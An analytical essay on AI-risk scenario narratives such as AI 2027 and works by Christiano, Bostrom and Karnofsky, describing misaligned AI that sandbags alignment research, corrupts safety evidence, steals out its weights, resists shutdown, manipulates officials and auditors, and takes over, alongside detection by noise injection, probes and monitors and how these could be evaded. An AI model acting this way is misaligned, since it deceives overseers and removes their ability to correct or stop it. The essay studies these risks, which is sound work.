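# Scenario narratives in which misaligned AI steers the institutions overseeing it

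## The scenarios and the institutions they describe

A scenario narrative is a concrete story, with dates, of how events could unfold, written to explore or forecast the future. People who study AI risk have published several since 2025. In some, an AI with its own goals influences the people in charge of it instead of fighting them. It underperforms on research that could expose it, shapes the evidence its overseers see, advises their leaders and sways the public. Each of these is an influence channel, a route by which an AI's output changes what its overseers believe or decide.

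How seriously to take such a story depends on whether it is meant as a forecast, a warning or a thought experiment. A forecast is a claim that the events are likely, or at least more likely than any other equally detailed sequence of events, and anyone can check it once the dates have passed. A warning is the weaker claim that the events are plausible enough, and bad enough, to act on now. If people heed it and nothing happens, that doesn't refute it. A thought experiment is meant only to show what would follow if its assumptions held, and it leaves open whether they will.

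*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is meant as a forecast. The web edition, from the AI Futures Project, gives its aim as "predictive accuracy" and denies that the story is a recommendation. The five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material as a readable story. Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to produce the sequel to an earlier scenario. The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next, and when they reached the end they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

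That procedure gives a best guess at each step, but this does not make the whole story probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that he and his coauthors gave the particular goals of the story's AI something like a 10% or 20% chance, and added that any guess that specific will be unlikely. They are also less confident about later dates. They call the part up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and by the story's October 2027 they compare their task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Every scene in which an AI deliberately tries to influence its overseers comes after 2026, in the less grounded part. Of the story's two endings, only the bad one is a full forecast. They wrote it first because it seemed most plausible to them. The other is conditional, and describes what they thought would most likely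 leave humans in control from the same starting point.

The second main text is closer to a thought experiment. On January 11, 2026, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* by Steven Veld, a fellow of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), with Lifland and Kokotajlo heavily involved in choosing the events. Veld's two main changes to the world of *AI 2027* are that the leading US company has close competitors and the misaligned AI resists being shut down. He keeps the dates the same so that the effect of the changes is easier to see. One of his smaller changes, which is important here, is that AI persuasion and manipulation play a larger part. Since Veld assumed this at the outset, the story's scenes of persuasion illustrate the assumption but cannot support it.

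Policy planners mostly use scenarios differently. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, contains five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG picked them partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test a policy against all five, and does not try to predict a single outcome. The AI Futures Project has since moved toward advocacy. Its AI 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July, proposes delaying superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) until 2040.

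### The two plots

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the US field, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. OpenBrain numbers its models, up to Agent-5. During 2026 the models become good enough at coding to speed up OpenBrain's own research. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-3, a superhuman coder, follows in March, and by September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and has different goals from OpenBrain's. Agent-3, serving as monitor, detects signs of sabotage. The safety team writes a memo, a whistleblower leaks it in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee narrowly votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. According to a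 short summary by the AI Futures Project, the government then spreads the AI through the military and among policymakers, and once there are enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. It ends up with a superintelligence that serves the committee, and the US strikes a deal with China's misaligned one.

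Veld gives OpenBrain two US rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. In September 2027, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover that it is misaligned. It helps run the company's security, and it uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At DeepCent, it joins forces with the Chinese model Deep-1, which is also misaligned. The memo leaks in October, as before. This time the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, Elaris's aligned model, to test each other, and has Agent-4 shut down even though human scientists find the results ambiguous. Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to political leaders in several dozen countries, and more than a dozen governments begin to use it. After an Iranian drone strike on an Elaris datacenter in December, the AIs bargain. Deep-2, the successor of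 Deep-1, gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Humanity survives and prospers but loses three quarters of space, and most governments never hear about the deal.

### Misalignment and the chain of oversight

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sets out the goals, rules and principles it wants its models to follow in a document called the Spec. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. In the scenario, misalignment arises from training, which mostly rewards success at hard tasks. A small part of training aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims it cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so the models learn to look good.

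The AI Futures Project distinguishes two degrees of misalignment. Agent-3 is misaligned but has no plan, and it flatters users, sometimes covers up its failures and repeats the company line. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. It knows its goals differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company to reach them. Agent-4 causes most of the conflict in the story, but Agent-3 already distorts what its overseers hear. When asked about the AI race, it gives an answer that seems measured and sober to OpenBrain staff. An influence channel can therefore exist without a scheming model, so an experiment on flattery in real models can bear on a channel even if no model in it has hidden long-term goals.

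Agent-4 first sandbags on some alignment research, which is work on giving AI systems the intended goals and checking that they have them. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. Agent-4 does this only on the small fraction of the research that might succeed or expose it.

The overseers are all the people and bodies that can correct or stop an AI. In *AI 2027* they form a rough chain, in which the lower levels report evidence to the higher ones, which send back decisions.

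| Overseer | What it can do | Where an AI's influence enters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team, with Agent-3 as monitor | Test Agent-4, read signals from its internal activity, raise the alarm | Agent-4 sandbags alignment research and explains its work in needlessly confusing ways |
| OpenBrain's executives | Withdraw the model or order retraining | They get the safety evidence second hand and take strategic advice from the models |
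| Oversight Committee | Decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | It depends on briefings that rest on the same evidence |
| White House and Congress | Rewrite OpenBrain's contract, replace its CEO, issue subpoenas | In the race ending, the AI works among policymakers and helps them decide |
| Public | Put pressure on all of the above | The AI's persuasion smooths its rollout; in Veld's story, disguised bots spread its version of events |

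Before the crisis, only the safety team, the bottom link in the chain, directly sees Agent-4's research and test results. Everyone higher up relies on what the team can find and explain, so an AI that corrupts the evidence there has less need to persuade anyone else. The people higher up still matter because they can overrule a safety team that has read the evidence correctly.

The memo does not move up this chain in order. OpenBrain's executives read the safety team's case and hesitate. Congress and the public learn of it only because someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the White House creates the committee after the outcry. Humans had also weakened the chain months earlier, without AI help. When the government required security clearances, some people sympathetic to AI safety lost their posts because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute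 had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain took this to mean external deployment, which excluded models used only inside the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus give Agent-4 overseers who already know rather little. It is often hard to tell how much the later scenes depend on superhuman persuasion and how much on ordinary institutional failure.

### Why Agent-4 stays

Earlier takeover scenarios often had the AI break out of its datacenter. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is possible but not the most likely course, because the AI in their scenario, Agent-4, has more to gain by staying. Someone would eventually notice an escape, and Agent-4 would then lose OpenBrain's trust. If it stays and keeps looking aligned, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and eventually the job of designing Agent-5. If Agent-4 can give Agent-5 the goals it prefers, it gets a more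 capable ally that OpenBrain itself pays for and runs.

The argument depends on Agent-4 caring about something that outlasts any one copy of it. In *AI 2027*, single copies do not mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, much as a company does while its staff come and go.

In a footnote the authors give three reasons why they may be wrong:

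- Aligning a successor might be difficult. Agent-4 starts with the problem its developers had, minimal knowledge of how an AI's goals work and a small set of ad hoc methods for changing them. If it cannot solve that problem, waiting for Agent-5 gains it little.
- Getting caught might not cost much. With a rival close behind, OpenBrain might apply hasty and ineffective alignment techniques to the copies still in the datacenter and carry on.
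- Copies outside the datacenter could act more aggressively and more quickly, because they would no longer need human approval.

The second reason is stronger than its place in a footnote suggests, because the race ending supports it. OpenBrain does more or less catch Agent-4, but responds with a tweak to the Spec and some retraining that make the warning signs go away. If discovery leads only to that, fear of it is a weak reason for Agent-4 to stay put. The view that this fear would hold Agent-4 back is still partly defensible, because an escape would leave stronger evidence. The case against Agent-4 in September is circumstantial, and executives can explain it away, but a copy of the model running on someone else's servers would be much harder to dismiss.

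The authors also find it very plausible that OpenBrain would never have caught Agent-4, and they suspect that Agent-4 might have needed only a little sandbagging and lying to align its successor to itself. Staying at OpenBrain looks better for Agent-4 the less noticeable its influence can be.

In Veld's story the AI leaves, though it weighs staying and leaving in much the same way. Agent-4 sees a significant chance that OpenBrain will detect it and then shut it down, retrain it or restrict it, which makes waiting less attractive. It still treats copying itself out as a last resort, since it would then have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful friends. Merely failing to prevent China from stealing it solves all three problems. Leaving also gives the AI new overseers to influence, many of whom know less about it than OpenBrain's safety team did. At DeepCent, Deep-1 steers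 the Chinese experts toward doubting the American test results, and after its public release Agent-4 spends its time winning over heads of government.

### When the authors expect it

Many people read the title as a prediction of the date, so in November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the web edition clarifying that 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode can fall well before the median because the technology could arrive decades late but not decades early. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the story places that milestone in March 2027.

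In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised this to about 75% in July. Their forecast dates had already moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" going from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before.

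The large change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster, and costs little enough that a company can run many copies. Agent-4 is roughly such a system. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance at 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

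Their biggest reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 75% figure covers a broad set of quantitative predictions, not just the speedup, so the two results are consistent. Still, the speedup surprised the group, because the most aggressive run of their own model in August had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their forecast changed this much in three months largely because of one report about one company, so it could change again.

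Others have changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The report has no evidence on that step. In late November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert, at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%.

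For the influence channels, the speed of AI progress matters more than the year. Veld expects many of the same dynamics if the events come in 2030 or 2035, so long as AI still improves very quickly once it does its own research. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher by four months, from August to December, and the overseers must judge an ambiguous memo during that time. *AI 2027* says the pace of 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower. At the slowest of these paces, the same committee would have about 20 months, long enough to run the safety team's tests again before voting.

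## Earlier stories, with and without a scheming AI

Several older stories about AI steering its overseers unfold over years rather than the months in *AI 2027*, and in some of them no AI sets out to deceive anyone. An AI steers intentionally when it chooses an output because of what the output will lead its overseers to believe or decide, as Agent-4 does when it deliberately sandbags. It steers unintentionally when training or competition has favored outputs that happen to mislead people, without the AI trying to mislead them. For example, a chatbot can steer people this way if it flatters them because earlier users rated flattery highly. Intentional steering doesn't require malice either, since the machines in the oldest of these stories deceive people for their own good.

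### Asimov's Machines and Bostrom's covert preparation

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four supercomputers known as the Machines run the world economy of 2052, one for each region. They cannot force anyone to obey, but executives supply them with data and mostly follow the instructions they get back. Stephen Byerley, who holds the world's highest office, notices small failures that ought to be impossible: too much steel, a canal in Mexico two months behind schedule, a Spanish mercury mine producing less than it should. The officials who run the four regions all play these down. Byerley finds that people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring instructions to discredit the Machines and wants to ban the society.

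The robot expert Susan Calvin thinks instead that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law against harming humans, and she thinks the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would wreck the economy, so they protect themselves first, by easing hostile people out of positions where they could do damage. If an executive tends to disobey, the Machine knows this from past data and biases its next answer so that the disobedience produces the result it wanted anyway. It also keeps the harm small, as with one man who loses his factory but gets another job.

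The Machines, then, want human welfare as they understand it. They act through the advice they give, and they intend to deceive. They also control some of the evidence. The canal's engineer insists that the Machine first gave him a different answer, but officials check his claim by running his data through the Machine again, and the new answer puts the blame on him. Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she admits it. He has two explanations for the same errors, human sabotage and Machine policy, and no independent way to choose between them.

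Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover by an AI that isn't benevolent and deliberately deceives people. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, the scenario begins when researchers build an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself until it causes an intelligence explosion. The AI then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. It acts openly only after that. Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would help, and Max Tegmark later imagined an AI-run media empire along similar lines. Bostrom's AI could have almost any goal, since power is useful for most of them.

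Bostrom calls the moment when the AI stops cooperating the "treacherous turn." One variant in the book closely resembles *AI 2027*. An AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a new system that has similar goals might not mind being shut down. It could malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure think they have learned something valuable and trust the next system more. The AI would then be influencing the engineers through the safety evidence itself. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 can help its successor more directly, because OpenBrain lets it design that successor.

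Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do combined. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. He argued that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without any such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. His objection has less force against an AI that already holds a trusted position in a company or government, because such an AI gets its power from the people who delegate to it. In September 2027, Agent-4 only has to outthink a safety team rather than a whole civilization.

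### Christiano's systems that satisfy the measurements

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano opens *What failure looks like* (2019) by doubting that catastrophe will come from a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. His alternative has two parts, which roughly correspond to unintended and intended steering.

The part without a schemer is about measurement. If Alice's campaign wants Bob's vote, it can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Trial and error doesn't help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick result to check. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, and institutions that use it drift toward pursuing stand-ins for what people want. Police reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures. Investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money has had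 an impact. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

The other part is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is how it gains more. Early on, such systems make themselves useful and look harmless. They might give reasonable policy recommendations so that more people consult them. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Humans would need automated monitors to keep up, but the monitors would be under the same pressure to seek influence. The breaking point comes when humanity could no longer recover from many systems failing at once, probably during a war or some other crisis. Christiano does not know how often training would produce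 influence-seekers, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

"Influence" means more than persuasion in this essay. A commenter complained that a Vox article took the word to mean sway over people, when it covers any tendency to gain power and numbers, including by force. Christiano also admits that the essay's two parts are not clearly separate. If an automated police force starts seizing resources, its stand-in goal may have broken down, or it may never have been pursuing that goal, and the two cases can look the same from the outside.

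Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* presents the measurement problem as a narrative. A system is outer aligned if the objective people train it on is one they would want it to achieve, and inner aligned if it really pursues that objective. Inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in this story. The AIs more or less pursue the objective they were trained on, which is to make things look good to well-equipped human judges.

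At first people can follow what is happening. AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds, design drones and help the US military decide which ones to buy. Then the designs become too complicated to judge. People no longer understand what the robots in the factories are doing, so they can't train a system to produce factory plans that look good to them. Instead they train on results, such as whether products sell, account balances rise and American cities stay safe in war games.

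Training on results soon produces scandals. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine. These problems are easy to fix. People heavily penalize any fraud discovered later, correct false audits, and check on the city by satellite. Then they audit the auditors and install hundreds more cameras.

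Each patch works but also changes what the systems learn. A system that used to aim for a good report now also aims for nothing to look suspicious next year. For a long time this is almost as good as behaving well, because problems are very likely to be reported. That stops being true once the systems can prevent the reports without preventing the problems. By then machines have built most of the sensors and the network that carries their data.

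Human judgment weakens over the same period. Chief executives can talk as if they understand their companies because AI assistants supply their talking points, and some regulators adopt policies that AI-assisted lobbyists push. People train watchdog systems to warn them of dangers, and for a time the warnings lead to real changes, but a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report one but cannot demonstrate it in a way humans understand. People stop reacting to the warnings. In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the datacenters, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill the humans who try to intervene.

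The AIs in Christiano's story steer their overseers by controlling the evidence people see, but whether they intend to deceive has no simple answer. Colluding with an auditor is deception by any ordinary standard, yet the systems have no hidden goal and pursue the measurements that people gave them. The long middle of the story requires even less intent to deceive, since each system can simply avoid trouble while people gradually lose track of the whole.

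Early on, people can still shut everything down, and many are frightened enough to want to. They keep going because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and their AI systems can show them good forecasts of this. The AI therefore changes its overseers' decisions by telling them something true. In a December 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano explained how people lose the option of stopping. Once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

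The ending is the least convincing part. Blinding the world's sensors would take many AI systems, and a single inspector AI could earn a large reward by exposing the plan. When readers raised this, Christiano replied that the AIs are not all on the same team, but that many of them would benefit if humans were deluded. The plan could also consist of steps that do not look clearly bad to humans even after every catch is pointed out, so an inspector would have nothing clearly bad to show them. Christiano conceded that the story is more pessimistic on this point than his default view.

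Christiano did not present the story as his central forecast. Compared with what he expects, it assumes that alignment is somewhat harder, that society handles AI more competently and that the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, but they are not independent, so multiplying the figures would not give the story's probability. He thinks it also likely that AIs would be committing fraud and theft everywhere much earlier, until the machinery for correcting them collapsed. He guesses that 3 to 30 years would pass between a "kind of weird" world and runaway technological change. The story is set near the 3-year end, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks a much slower change would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

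Christiano also sketches a variant with scheming AIs, which have some unrelated goal and do well in training only to gain power later. They would only have to stop people from taking back what the AIs control, and would not need to corrupt the sensors. He expects failure to come somewhat earlier in this variant. It has more possible technical solutions, but building more and better sensors would help much less.

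### Cotra and Karnofsky on learning not to get caught

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) moved the problem from the world economy into a training run. Cotra imagines a developer who trains one powerful neural network on many difficult tasks, such as software development, novel writing and forecasting, and rewards it according to human feedback. Human raters make mistakes, so, as at OpenBrain, a model that tells them what they want to hear can score higher than one that is always honest. A model that understands people and its own training well enough can work out when honesty will raise its score. It might want the reward itself or something that reward helps it get. In either case it chooses its answers for their effect on the raters, so it is steering them intentionally.

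Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, repeats an analogy of Cotra's in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only an interview or work trial that the child designs. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run; and schemers, who want the money and the power. A sycophant may well deceive the child on purpose, but has no long-term plan. An AI could therefore steer its overseers intentionally without any ambition to take over.

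Developers will penalize whatever deception they catch. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) credits Cotra with the observation that a model can respond by learning to stop misbehaving or by learning to misbehave only where nobody is likely to notice. Both avoid the penalty, and Christiano finds it unclear which one training would produce. The ways to cheat he describes range from flattering the evaluator to faking logs, compromising a server and finally disempowering humanity so that nobody can correct the reward. He doubts that developers would see models move steadily through that range, because a half-measure that gets caught is a mistake from the model's point of view. Still, he says that if the problem is real, clear experimental evidence will probably come first.

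Karnofsky describes a scenario in which models learn to avoid detection. It starts with customer service AIs that give out false information. Companies train this away, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later, AIs doing research fake data to make their new algorithms look good, and others form relationships with the people who train them and manipulate them into giving better feedback. Companies penalize this too, and the number of incidents drops again. But the AIs have learned to plan further ahead. An AI that once cared about today's rating now has to consider whether humans will discover its trick years later and punish it retroactively, which could give it a reason to want humans out of the way.

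Patches in Christiano's 2021 story produce systems that satisfy better and better measurements, but in Karnofsky's story they produce systems that plan against the people taking the measurements. These systems use nearly every channel of influence. AIs work closely with politicians on new laws. An obscure AI-rights party takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AIs have manipulated or bribed most of the party's members. AIs may also have manipulated or bribed some of the researchers who find AIs safe.

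In the best scene, a defender of rapid progress and a critic argue about a chart of concerning incidents. The defender points out that incidents are plummeting and that the most powerful models have the fewest. The critic answers that the AIs may just be getting cleverer and more patient. The chart is consistent with both views, much as Lance Armstrong's clean record was consistent with both honest cycling and a very sophisticated doping program. Interpretability could settle the matter, and later in the scenario it starts to produce hints that the AIs are seeking power, but people dispute whether the readings are reliable.

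Karnofsky's scenario requires companies to respond to each warning with more of the same training and to underfund the research that might show whether it worked. He is open about this assumption, calling the scenario his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risks. He also says its details are very unlikely to match the future, and he does not think his argument for worrying about misaligned AI is "anywhere near watertight".

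### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and their coauthors continued this line of thought without a story in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A government that lives on workers' taxes and relies on human soldiers has reasons besides elections to keep its citizens content. If AI does the work, those reasons weaken, and so do the ways people deliberately exert control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Because economic power shapes politics and culture, these effects reinforce each other, and the loss of human influence could become permanent.

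*Gradual Disempowerment* does not require AIs that intend to deceive or that want anything beyond what their owners or institutions ask of them. In this it resembles the measurement half of *What failure looks like*, where Christiano describes institutions that drift because they pursue what they can measure. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, institutions drift because they no longer depend on people, which better measurement alone would not fix. The argument also goes beyond the idea of an influence channel, because overseers' decisions might lose most of their effect even if the overseers believed only true things and decided sensibly.

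One reply is that if each person's AI does what that person wants, people can ask it whether they are losing influence, get an honest answer and act while they still have power. This is a good objection to any version in which people fail to notice. It is weaker where they notice but cannot coordinate, as in Christiano's 2021 story, where people know they are losing track but carry on because of competition with China. Another reply is that a gradual decline leaves time to respond, which is why Christiano finds slower versions of his story less scary.

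People can also object that the idea of gradual disempowerment is too loose. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, summarizes a post in which Krueger offers ten ways to think about it, and they do not all describe the same process. In one, it is basically the continuation of capitalism. In another, AI is so good that people end up outsourcing everything to it. In a third, the AI takes over by putting humanity in an invisible prison and then does whatever it wants. If the process is continued capitalism, a skeptic can fairly ask how much worse it would be than what people live with already. Christiano expected this dispute in 2019, when he wrote that there would be legitimate arguments about whether the purposes of AI systems were really so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. If the process is an invisible prison, an AI has taken over, and the story no longer differs from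 one about a scheming AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the narrower conclusion that people who succeed in aligning AI could still end up worse off, despite material abundance, if they fail to set up the right system for deploying and controlling it.

The versions without a scheming AI are easier to believe because they require so little of the AI. No AI has to hide a goal from people who are looking for it, and no group of AIs has to coordinate or keep a secret. Ordinary systems that do what their owners ask are enough. But these versions require human institutions to fail for far longer. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and its successor have to keep OpenBrain and the government on their side for months. A slow decline has to continue for years despite auditors, courts, journalists and several rounds of elections in many countries. Either people never agree that anything is wrong, because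 by most measures their lives keep getting better, or they see the decline clearly and no country is willing to stop first.

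## Sandbagging alignment research

By September 2027 in the story, Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's research, including alignment research on models like itself. It does nearly all of this work properly, because training has given it an impulse to solve whatever task it receives and because humans would notice if it stopped being useful and train that behavior away. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that most alignment research would neither solve the alignment problem nor expose Agent-4, so it can do that part well at little risk and sandbag only on the rest. It also underperforms on capabilities research that would lead to its replacement.

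Meanwhile, Agent-4 works out how to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec. Giving a successor one set of goals is technically very similar to giving it another, so Agent-4 can do most of this research openly. It hides the rest through obfuscation and perhaps hacking. It can also try designs for Agent-5 that contain literal copies of Agent-4, an option that humans mostly lack.

Agent-4 most needs to learn how to control a successor's goals, but this is also the research it least wants humans to finish. It has to make progress while the people reading its experiments conclude that nobody has learned much. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this plausible mainly by giving Agent-4 a large advantage in numbers and speed. It runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, while OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers with access to the project.

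### What the plan requires

Selective sandbagging needs at least four things:

- Agent-4 needs a hidden goal that stays stable for months. The scenario makes this harder than it has to be. Agent-4's goals are a mess of drives picked up in training, and in two months the copies live through about a decade of shared "history", enough time for new ideas to spread among them and mutate.
- It has to recognize which projects matter, often before anyone has results. If it sabotages too few, one that it ignored may expose it, and if it sabotages too many, the drop in quality will show. It must also tell real work from tests. OpenBrain makes that easy, because its honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work.
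- The copies have to behave consistently. If one copy solves a problem that a thousand others reported as hopeless, humans have something to compare. The authors' answer is that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organization and have no real factions.
- Humans must be unable to check the results. Agent-3 monitors read every line of code, but the authors calculate that a monitoring budget of 1% of OpenBrain's computing power would cover only about a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes, the single runs through the network that make up its thinking.

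Of these, the difficulty of checking has the most direct experimental support. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors with AI assistance did little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest research. Pure sandbagging should be even harder to spot, because the work can be free of errors and still be worse than what the model could have done.

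### How noise and probes expose Agent-4

OpenBrain partly catches Agent-4 anyway. Agent-3 finds that adding "noise" (small random changes) to the weights of copies of Agent-4 makes the copies better at some alignment tasks. The technique is real, and the scenario links to the paper on it, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. The paper found that noise can considerably improve the performance of models prompted or trained to sandbag.

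Adding random noise to a sandbagging model could raise its score, likely because at some noise levels the mechanism that suppresses a skill breaks before the skill does. The skill comes from a huge amount of training and probably survives a little damage. The suppression may be more delicate, since the model has to recognize when to underperform and then produce a believable failure. A model that isn't sandbagging has no such mechanism, so noise should mostly lower its score.

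Agent-4 anticipates this test and tries to disguise the pattern by also sandbagging on some miscellaneous tasks that it guesses the researchers will use as a control group. The test works in the story partly because this guess is wrong. If it had been right, noise would have improved performance on both groups of tasks, and the results would not have singled out alignment research.

The other warning comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag topics such as deception. OpenBrain's probes indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover quite a lot. This may be innocent, since alignment research requires thinking about these topics, but the safety team worries because the probes sometimes fire when Agent-4 is working on something else. OpenBrain cannot rule out that all of these alarms are false positives.

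The team's third piece of evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Experiments on them show fairly clearly that if OpenBrain's models were adversarially misaligned, they would stay misaligned through training and the company couldn't tell. This finding is a good reason not to trust Agent-4's clean test results, but it isn't evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, because it would be equally true if Agent-4 were honest.

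The evidence against Agent-4 is therefore circumstantial. When a noisy copy solves a problem that the normal copy failed, the researchers learn that the normal copy had the ability, but not why it didn't use it. Training may have made it overcautious on that kind of question, or the prompt may have been bad. A readable record of Agent-4 planning the failure would show that it was deliberate, but Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", an internal language that neither humans nor Agent-3 can follow.

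### A worked example

How strong could such evidence be? The following example is invented, and none of its figures come from the scenario or from an experiment. Suppose that 20% of models like Agent-4 are scheming. Probes fire in 90% of scheming models and 60% of honest ones. Noise improves alignment scores in 70% of scheming models and 10% of honest ones, so it is seven times likelier under sandbagging. Out of 1,000 such models:

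| Evidence so far | Scheming models | Honest models | Share that are scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Probes fire | 180 | 480 | about 27% |
| Probes fire and noise improves alignment scores | 126 | 48 | about 72% |

The probes move the estimate very little because they fire in 60% of honest models as well as 90% of schemers, so a positive result multiplies the odds of scheming by only 1.5. The noise result has a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by 7. Together they raise the odds from 0.25 (a 20% probability) to about 2.6 (72%).

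The final figure assumes that the two signs are independent within each group, so honest models whose probes fire are no more likely than other honest models to improve with noise, and the same is true of schemers. A single innocent cause of both signs could make this assumption false. For example, safety training might have made some honest models overly cautious about the subject of deception. The probes might detect this caution, and noise might disrupt it and raise the models' scores. If all 80 honest models that improve with noise were also among the 480 whose probes fire, the bottom row would have 80 honest models instead of 48, and the share of schemers would be 61%.

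The noise result might even be no evidence of scheming at all. The 10% rate might come from tests on ordinary models, while honest models that do alignment research all day improve with noise as often as schemers do. The estimate would then stay at 27%. Dependence between the two signs can also justify an estimate above 72%, if their innocent causes rarely occur together.

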